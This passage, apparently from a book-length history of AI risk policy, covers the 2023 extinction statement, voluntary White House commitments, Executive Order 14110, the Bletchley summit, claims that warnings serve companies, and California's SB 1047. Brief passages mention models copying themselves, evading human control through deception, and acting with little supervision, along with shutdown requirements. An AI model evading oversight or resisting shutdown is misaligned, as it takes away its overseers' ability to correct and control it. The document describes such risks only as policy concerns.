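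Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short because a longer text might bury the message and give people small details to object to. Asked why it proposed no policy, he said he hoped it would inspire people to think of some. The preamble says the aim was to make it easier to voice fears about AI risk and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. The second aim makes sense if people were keeping quiet because they thought they would be alone or look foolish.

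Signing the March letter was a bigger commitment than signing the statement. An AI company whose head signed the letter would have had to stop training larger models at once, and outsiders would have noticed if it hadn't. The statement doesn't specify any action or who should take it. Altman had criticised the letter for lacking nuance, and the 22-word statement had much less, but he could sign it without changing anything at his company. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) suggests that the statement appealed to company heads largely because it made their technology sound powerful and left their options open.

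Not everyone signed for that reason. Bengio and Stuart Russell signed both texts, so they were evidently willing to ask for more. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such problem in time. The statement was also more successful because of its timing. By the end of May, Hinton had resigned, Altman had testified, and talking about AI ending humanity was less embarrassing than it had been in March.

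The statement's organisers got what they said they wanted. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said almost immediately that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully", and in June he announced that Britain would hold an international summit on AI safety. The linguist Emily Bender argued that people should worry about the harm companies were already doing, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

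### What the companies promised the White House

President Joe Biden's administration had called Altman and other chief executives to the White House in early May. On 21 July it announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had accepted eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) records companies' promises to have people inside and outside the company attack their models before release to find weaknesses, including any ability to help make weapons or to copy themselves. The companies also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to publish reports on what their models can and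 cannot do. The other promises covered rewards for outsiders who find flaws, labels for AI-generated images and sound, research on social risks, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than any already released, so the promise to test before release did not apply to any product on sale at the time of the announcement. The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same subjects took effect. Aguirre told Axios that the commitments were "not nearly up to the task".

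No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their word. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check this using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

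These scores probably understate what the companies did. Wang and colleagues gave credit only for public evidence, and a company has good reasons to keep its defences against theft secret. Some of the 16 hardly develop models at all, so they had few weights to protect. But the public cannot tell whether a company is keeping its promise secretly or ignoring it, which is a serious flaw in a promise meant to earn public trust.

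Nobody withdrew the commitments after the change of president in 2025. That March, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Anthropic had taken them off its website, but that its co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them.

### Speeches in Strasbourg and a closed room in Washington

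On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament in Strasbourg. She called for a global panel on AI, similar to the one that assesses climate science, and urged the Parliament and member states to finish the EU's AI Act quickly. In the same speech she offered European start-ups the use of the EU's supercomputers to train their models. The offer did not necessarily conflict with the warning, since start-ups were a long way from building superintelligence, but it shows how easily a politician could adopt the statement without giving anything up. The speech had no legal force, and the Commission had proposed the AI Act, which is binding, two years before the statement existed.

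On the same day in Washington, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, held the first of nine "AI Insight Forums". Musk, Altman, Zuckerberg and other executives sat with trade unionists and civil rights leaders in front of more than 60 senators. Reporters and the public could not attend, and senators had to listen instead of questioning the guests in the usual way. Hawley called it a giant cocktail party for the big technology companies. Schumer said afterwards that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI.

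The question was as easy to agree with as the extinction statement, and for much the same reason, since nobody had to say which role. One of the last forums, in December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios" by name. After the forums, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap in May 2024. They recommended spending at least 32 billion dollars a year on non-military AI research and left most of the legislation to the Senate's committees. The roadmap had no legal force, and party control of the Senate changed the following January.

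### Biden's executive order

Biden went further on 30 October, when he signed Executive Order 14110. A president cannot impose new duties on companies without a basis in law, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry and demand information from it for national defence.

The order required companies to tell the government when they were training, or planning to train, a very powerful model, defined as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations. They had to report how they protected the model from theft, who held its weights, and how it had performed in safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, because officials feared that these could help somebody design a pathogen. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ calculations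 a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ calculations in just under twelve days, though real training is always slower than the theoretical maximum.

This was the kind of threshold Altman had described to the Senate. It is crude, because a better-designed model can do more with less computing power. But a company knows roughly how much computing power a training run will take in advance, so the threshold addressed Altman's complaint that the pause letter did not specify where to draw the line. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training had used about a fifth of the threshold amount, so the reporting duty, like the July commitments, was aimed at the next generation of models.

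The dangers that could make a model subject to the order also included the ability to evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", which put the fear of losing control into an official definition.

The reporting duties were binding, and the 1950 act allows for criminal penalties, but the duties gave officials no power to block a model that failed its tests. The order in effect granted one of the pause letter's lesser requests, the tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, which the letter had listed among its longer-term policies. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

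### The summit at Bletchley Park

Sunak's summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. In September his deputy, Oliver Dowden, had told a conference in Washington that it was "aimed specifically at frontier AI", Axios reported. By then Aguirre considered the summit the best hope of slowing AI development, and thought it essential that China take a leading part.

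China attended the summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or not, and that one source of the danger was the difficulty of keeping such systems aligned with human intentions. They promised to study the risks together, develop policies suited to their own circumstances and meet again. The declaration set no limits and provided no means of inspection. Nobody has renounced it, although later summits focused less on safety.

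A week earlier, Sunak had quoted the extinction statement and said that humanity could, in the most extreme case, lose control of AI completely. He then said that people need not be "losing sleep" over this now, and that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He argued that a government cannot write sensible laws for something it does not yet understand. That is a fair argument for a short delay, and the White House had also made it in 2016.

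In a speech in London on the summit's first day, US Vice President Kamala Harris broadened the meaning of "existential". She asked whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. It might be for him, but using the word that way makes it harder to talk about the narrower danger that Sunak had invited people to discuss.

The most useful results were two new institutions. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, and Harris announced an American one within the Commerce Department. Both were to test advanced models and develop testing methods. On the second day, leading companies and a group of mostly Western governments, without China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The agreement was voluntary, so a company could refuse, and neither institute could stop a release if it found something alarming.

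Both institutes still exist, though each government dropped "safety" from its institute's name in 2025. They are now the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. In July 2026, Anthropic listed both among the outside organisations that had tested its models.

### A response or a change of language?

In 2023, governments mostly changed how they talked about catastrophic risk from AI, though they also took some action. Biden's reporting requirements were the only new legal obligation the risk led to for frontier developers, and they lasted less than fifteen months. The AI safety institutes did some independent testing, but only when companies agreed to it. No authority gained the power to halt a training run. The international agreement was unusual for including China, but the countries agreed only on a description of the problem.

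The organisers of the pause letter gave mixed assessments on its first anniversary. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that companies had admitted the danger and then, "if anything", sped up. He applauded the official measures but found the most powerful systems "still largely ungoverned". In its anniversary newsletter, the Future of Life Institute celebrated "an unbelievable amount of progress and momentum". These judgements are compatible, given how little governments had done before.

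Some people think the weak response was about right. The Internet Governance Project (2026), criticising Anthropic for reviving the idea of a pause, observed that three years had passed since the letter and "humans are still around". This is a good reason to distrust anyone who expected disaster by 2026, but the letter gave no such date. Its signatories wanted time to develop safety protocols and laws before systems became much stronger, and the lack of a catastrophe in three years is little evidence of whether that time would have been well spent.

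The pattern of the earlier decades also continued. Requests that demanded nothing of companies, such as calling the risk a priority, won almost universal support. Requests that they publish more or accept outside testers got partial and uneven compliance. The two requests that could have stopped a company from training a model were the pause and the licence proposed by Altman, himself a chief executive, and neither was adopted. This doesn't prove that the companies' interests decided the outcome, since a licensing agency is also harder to design than a declaration, and seven months is a short time for Congress to act.

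The language did have some practical effect. In 2022, an official who wanted to regulate loss of control over AI would first have had to explain that it was not science fiction. By the end of 2023, that official could cite a declaration signed by 28 countries, a presidential order and the heads of the AI companies. Lawmakers could also copy the order's technical definitions. California's 2025 law on frontier AI used the order's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, even though Trump had revoked the order eight months earlier.

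## The charge that extinction warnings serve the companies

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. A week later the technology investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which accused company heads of using such fears to get rules that would protect them from competitors. Later in June the editors of the journal Nature complained that talk of doomsday weakened the case for regulating the industry. Both thought the companies stood to gain, but Andreessen expected the warnings to lead to too much regulation while Nature expected too little, so they can hardly both be right about the main effect.

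### Danger as advertising

In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims but turns the promise into a threat. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that its technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things, and Doctorow calls this imaginary product a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns the public about the ray helps Meta sell it. Vice applied the idea to artificial general intelligence, joking that people tell you a technology could ruin everyone "when they're selling something".

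Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, made a similar complaint about the pause letter, which had cited their paper on the dangers of language models. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as tools for telling synthetic images from real ones. But they thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do, encouraged people to trust the output, and shifted responsibility from the builders to the machines. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output.

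In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the four experts, says that the letter's narrative benefits the supporters of the Future of Life Institute. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. The letter was a poor advertisement for the leading companies, since it asked them to stop work. But Musk founded a competing company within months, and a pause at OpenAI would have suited him.

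Andrew Ng, the former head of AI work at Google and Baidu, gave the most commercial version of the charge in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He wrote that some entrepreneurs use the danger to attract investors, because a technology that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". He added that fear brings cheap publicity and lets a company present its own product as the safe one. Andreessen suspected the motive was vanity, and quoted the mathematician John von Neumann, who said after the atomic bomb that some people confess guilt "to claim credit for the sin".

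Ball's version of the charge, from October 2026, is more about authority than sales. On the BBC programme *Newsnight* that September, Hinton said that an estimate above 10 percent for the chance of human extinction was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has spent years preparing people to react like this. His complaint that journalists defer to the people who build AI is fair, but it applies equally when an engineer tells them the technology is safe.

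The companies that profit most from AI mostly play down the danger, though one would expect them to do most of the warning if talk of extinction sold AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the fear overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

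Altman's language also became milder as OpenAI grew richer. In 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "there'll be great companies" in the meantime. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction.

A defender of the charge could answer that fear is most useful to a young company, which has to convince investors and researchers that its work matters, and that an established company can stop using it. This is probably the best version of the argument, and it fits OpenAI, which began as a non-profit devoted to safe AI. But it doesn't show that Altman was pretending in 2015. Investors also don't seem to need fear to be convinced. Andreessen calls AI possibly "the most important – and best – thing our civilization has ever created", which makes the product sound as powerful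 as the warnings do.

### Rules that would burden rivals

Andreessen took his argument about regulatory capture from the history of Prohibition. Baptists wanted a ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was ruining the country, and bootleggers got rich by selling alcohol illegally. In his AI version, the Baptists sincerely fear extinction, while the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulations that small competitors cannot meet. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. His example is the American banking law of 2010. Its supporters wanted to break up the biggest banks, but he says those banks are now much larger. Fortune (2023) reported that he was still making the comparison on his firm's podcast that July.

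Licensing rules could plausibly favour large AI companies over small ones. If meeting the conditions of a licence costs 10 million dollars a year, a company with revenue of 10 billion spends 0.1% of its revenue on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of 10 million spends all of its revenue. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, cannot recall a model once people have copied it, so a law that required them to be able to withdraw it would in practice ban open release.

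Ng told an Australian newspaper in October 2023 that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source, according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. In a post that Futurism quoted, LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. In another part of the post, which DailyAI reproduced, he wrote that Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. He feared that a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control everything people see online.

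Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) covered the dispute over this charge. In reply to Ng, Hinton said his own departure from Google didn't fit the idea of a conspiracy by big technology companies.

The people making this charge also had a stake in AI. Andreessen and Ng invest in AI start-ups, and LeCun's employer was a leading publisher of open models. Andreessen's bootleggers also included people who received salaries or grants to study AI risk. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed the link to one supposed example and found researchers who already worked at Stanford and had reported benefits as well as dangers.

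Comparing what a company says in public with what it lobbies for is more informative than listing everybody's interests. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023) described technology leaders who called for regulation while lobbying hard to make the rules suit them. An early case is OpenAI, which privately urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default, as Time magazine reported in June 2023. A month before that report, Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The two requests don't strictly conflict, because he wanted licences only for systems far more powerful than GPT-4, but together they would have left every product OpenAI was then selling lightly regulated.

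Fortune (2023) noted that Altman had also said that year that he opposed regulatory capture. He later dropped his support for licensing. On 8 May 2025 he returned to the Senate for a hearing on winning the AI race, before what Fortune called "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers". A senator asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process, according to Coconote's machine transcript. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed out that he had endorsed licensing in the same building two years earlier, when the other party was in power.

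The question was loaded, and a person can oppose a heavy-handed process while favouring a light one. But the agency Altman proposed in 2023 would have required models to pass tests before release, which is prior approval, and he moved straight on to another subject without defending it. His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), told the senators that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be", but on this matter it behaved as a normal company would. One guess in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* is that he was simply representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

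The reversal is a reason to distrust Altman's requests for regulation, but it also counts against the capture theory. If OpenAI had wanted licensing to keep rivals out, it should have wanted it even more in 2025, when cheap open models from China had begun to compete with it. Instead Altman dropped the idea once the government lost interest in regulating. It seems more likely that OpenAI preferred light rules throughout, and asked for a regulator when some regulation looked likely anyway. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed California's 2024 safety bill.

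By the summer of 2026 the companies were asking for quite different things, most of which suited their own businesses. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) compares their positions. Huang defended open models, which give more customers a reason to buy Nvidia's chips. Zuckerberg argued that spreading powerful AI widely would protect people from control by a few companies and governments. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests, tighter controls on chips, and limits on distillation, which is training a model on the output of another developer's model, but he did not ask for a general ban on open models.

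Amodei's requests come closest to what Ng and LeCun had described, because his controls would hold back the Chinese open models that compete with Anthropic. But his mandatory tests would also bind Anthropic, and Huang's position helps Nvidia at least as much as Amodei's helps Anthropic. Altman's position is harder to classify, because OpenAI sells closed models but signed Huang's letter in support of open ones. Altman also talked to the White House about tools for slowing AI development, and he wanted the government to control those tools.

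### Distraction from present harms

In *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, Nature's editors argue that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it. They say this encourages investment, "weakens arguments for regulating the industry" and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a New York institute that studies the social consequences of AI, told them that the industry's letters draw "boundaries around who counts as an expert". Her colleague Sarah Myers West called much of the extinction talk "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" in the institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023).

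The philosopher Huw Price replied to Nature in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk nearer 1 in 100. In 1986 managers overruled engineers who had warned about the shuttle's seals, and it exploded, killing all seven people on board. As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species, Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. By that standard, anyone who sets the danger aside must be extraordinarily sure, and he thinks Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to be that sure.

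Price also objects to the editors' comparison of the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. He regards attacks on the motives of people who give warnings as a distraction, unless those motives affect the credibility of the advice. That exception matters a great deal here, because a chief executive's financial interest does affect credibility, much more than anything Nature could hold against an academic such as Stuart Russell. Price's rule also doesn't settle how to divide attention between a possible catastrophe and a harm that is already happening. He would like the same people to work on both, and Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argued that work on extreme and present risks can support each other.

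Researchers can at least test whether the warnings distract ordinary people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They recruited 3,000 people in February 2024, 3,000 in May and 4,800 in June through a service that pays study participants, and balanced each sample by gender and political ideology.

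One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

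The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some effects will look significant by chance, so they corrected for this. An asterisk marks the effects that were still significant at the 5 percent level after the correction.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
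| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not become consistently less concerned about immediate harms, and in February they became slightly more concerned. Only the drop of 0.42 in May favours the distraction claim. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted P = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger June study. Another study would be reasonable, but the evidence for the claim so far is weak. In June, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

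This does not establish what happens among legislators or journalists. The distraction claim is largely about limits such as the number of hearings a committee can hold or the space an editor has, whereas a survey respondent can rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them. Participants also read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards, which is not much like following years of news coverage. Hoes qualified her conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

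The evidence on whether extinction warnings distract officials from present harms is limited to scattered cases, and it is mixed. Sunak designed the Bletchley summit around frontier AI, which left most harms of existing systems off the main agenda. But when Blumenthal raised extinction at the Senate hearing earlier that year, the talk soon turned to jobs. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a British House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although the committee would not rule out a catastrophe. The article also contains the objection that rich countries' fears about the future increase investment in the digital economy while people in poorer countries bear the burdens now.

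Nature's prediction about regulation looked wrong in the short run. Four months after the editorial, Biden's executive order imposed reporting duties on frontier developers because of catastrophic risks, and also addressed discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

### Sacks against Anthropic and its donors

By 2025 a White House adviser was making the accusation. That October Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", 404 Media reported. He wanted companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory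 frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a rebuttal. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, who had dismissed the 2023 pause letter as virtue signalling, took Anthropic's side.

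Sacks was right that Anthropic had supported state regulation. But the California law it backed in 2025 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a company trying to hold back start-ups would be unlikely to choose a law that exempts them from those duties. Anthropic's stance also made it an enemy in the White House, which makes it less likely that the stance was a sophisticated strategy.

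In November Sacks widened the accusation, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of rich donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. She traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given sum. They included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been convicted of fraud. By her count they had spent more than $1 billion, and Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, was by far the largest source.

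Some of these donors also had money in Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, Moskovitz took part, and Bankman-Fried's company invested the following year. This conflict of interest is a stronger point than most of what Sacks said. But Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has condemned Anthropic as reckless, so the donors were hardly campaigning for one company. Weiss-Blatt's total covers work to study and reduce the risk, including technical research as well as publicity. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported nonpartisan work on the risks and also believed AI had enormous benefits.

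Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The gap is very weak evidence of American donors' influence, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people criticise official policy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better argument to Roytburg. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also rated immediate harms as more likely. If the donors spent a billion dollars on making Americans fear extinction, they achieved little for the money.

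Sacks had left his White House post by June 2026, when Fortune called him the "former AI czar", but he continued to question the motives behind the warnings. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that in September Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested a new wave of warnings was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the elections and with competition from open-source AI. Trump called the fear a hoax.

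### How a warning can be both sincere and useful

Many people who give these warnings have no AI company to protect. Wiener, Good and Joy wrote before today's AI industry existed. Fortune (2025) reported that Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit that started with 30 million dollars to build AI that could help make other companies' systems safe, and that he considers even a 1 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Hinton gave up his job. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Jacob Coxon, whose warning prompted Ball's article, had just resigned from Anthropic.

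Andreessen would answer that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" as well. Non-profits do need donors, and a dramatic resignation can make somebody famous. But a researcher at a frontier developer can usually earn far more by staying, so money is a poor explanation for leaving.

Belief is harder to separate from advantage in the case of the company heads, because both can come from the same conviction. Someone who thinks AI will be enormously powerful has a reason to fear it and a reason to build it before less careful people do. That conviction also impresses investors, who tend to choose the founders with the most compelling vision. The leading companies can therefore end up run by people who sincerely believe in the danger, without anyone planning it as marketing.

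Ng describes people who begin with mild statements about danger, receive attention or praise for them, and become more alarmist over time. They feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said in public. By the end they may sincerely believe what they say and still be exaggerating. The same process could just as easily lead an executive to understate the danger if his audience rewards him for being reassuring.

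A warning is stronger evidence that the speaker believes it if someone who didn't believe it would be unlikely to say the same thing. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a hypothetical executive really fears extinction, and that an executive who does would sign a public statement with probability 0.6. If signing is good for business, an executive who doesn't fear extinction might be just as likely to sign, and the chance that a signatory is sincere stays at 50 percent. If signing is bad for business, so that an executive without that fear would sign with a probability of only 0.1, the chance rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 percent. The extinction statement committed the companies to nothing, so Altman's signature is weak evidence of what he believed, while Hinton's resignation is much stronger evidence of what Hinton believed.

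Whether the people who warn of extinction are sincere doesn't show whether they are right. In his letter in The Batch, Ng lists the incentives to spread fear but ends by admitting that any particular person's motives are hard to guess. He prefers to argue about what a policy would do, for instance whether it would stifle open source. People who disagree with him about the danger can do the same, by checking whether a company's proposal would bind the company itself and whether the company keeps asking for it once the political pressure has gone. The licence Altman proposed in 2023 would have bound OpenAI's next models, but he did not keep asking for it.

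## 2024 and 2025: warnings written into law

Signing the extinction statement had not obliged the AI companies to do anything. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have created legal duties to address some of the same worries. Both houses of California's legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California and New York enacted milder laws in 2025. The European Union has the strictest rules now in force.

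### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, the threshold in Biden's executive order. The American Prospect reported that no known model had cost that much. The bill therefore concerned the next generation of models, as Biden's order did.

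It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon that a model had helped someone make. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The duties followed the life of a model:

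- Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown.
- Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could neither release the model nor use it in its own business.
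- After that, it had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The shutdown duty covered the training run, the model and any copies the developer controlled. A developer would not have had to switch off copies of an open model that other people had downloaded, because it does not control them. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify customers buying enough of it to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

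The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order against the developer. The court order was the closest thing in the bill to a power to halt, but California courts grant one only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury.

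Senator Wiener had already weakened the bill by then. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists the changes from the viewpoint of one of the bill's sponsors, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Legislators removed a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and gave its main tasks to an existing agency under a nine-member board. They also removed both the threat of perjury charges for false statements of compliance and fines for violations that had not yet endangered anyone. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. But some amendments made the bill stricter, for example by requiring companies to publish their protocols and audit reports.

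The senator said he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and the governor during a large budget deficit, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024). Several of the changes also addressed objections from Anthropic, which had said in July that it could not support the bill as it stood. Anthropic then wrote that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

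### Who supported it and who opposed it

In August the AI researchers Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it required no licence or official permission to train or release a model, and that companies would assess their own risks. Large developers had already voluntarily promised to do many of the things the bill required. They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This is not quite right, because audits and lawsuits cost money even if the danger never materialises.

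Musk called the decision "a tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill. It would have imposed requirements on his own company, xAI, if xAI trained a large enough model. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that staff at leading developers had also signed a letter of support. The letter called testing the most powerful models for severe harms "feasible and appropriate".

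Their employers mostly disagreed. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Wiener that it supported the aim of safe development but that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security and that different rules in every state would slow innovation. This was consistent with Altman's 2023 request for a federal agency. But the letter's evidence that Washington was dealing with the problem was the voluntary commitments and Biden's executive order, which lasted only another five months.

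Google sent letters against the bill, and The Voice of San Francisco listed Meta among the bill's critics. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned to kill it and hired a lobbyist who was close to Newsom, according to The American Prospect. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, also hired a well-connected lobbyist, its first in California. Both firms said they spoke for small companies, but both had invested in OpenAI.

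The most detailed objections came in a letter from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that AI safety science was in its infancy and that developers had no standard test to determine with confidence whether a model might cause critical harm, yet the bill would make them liable on that basis. She thought the bill focused too much on hypothetical dangers and neglected misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. She also expected developers to stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what other people did with them, and feared that nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

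Lofgren was right about the tests. Her worry about kill switches applies less to the final bill, which required developers to be able to shut down only the models and copies they controlled, and developers can already withdraw those. Ng told KQED that the bill should have regulated harmful uses instead of the technology, and that researchers would find fewer flaws if they had fewer open models to study.

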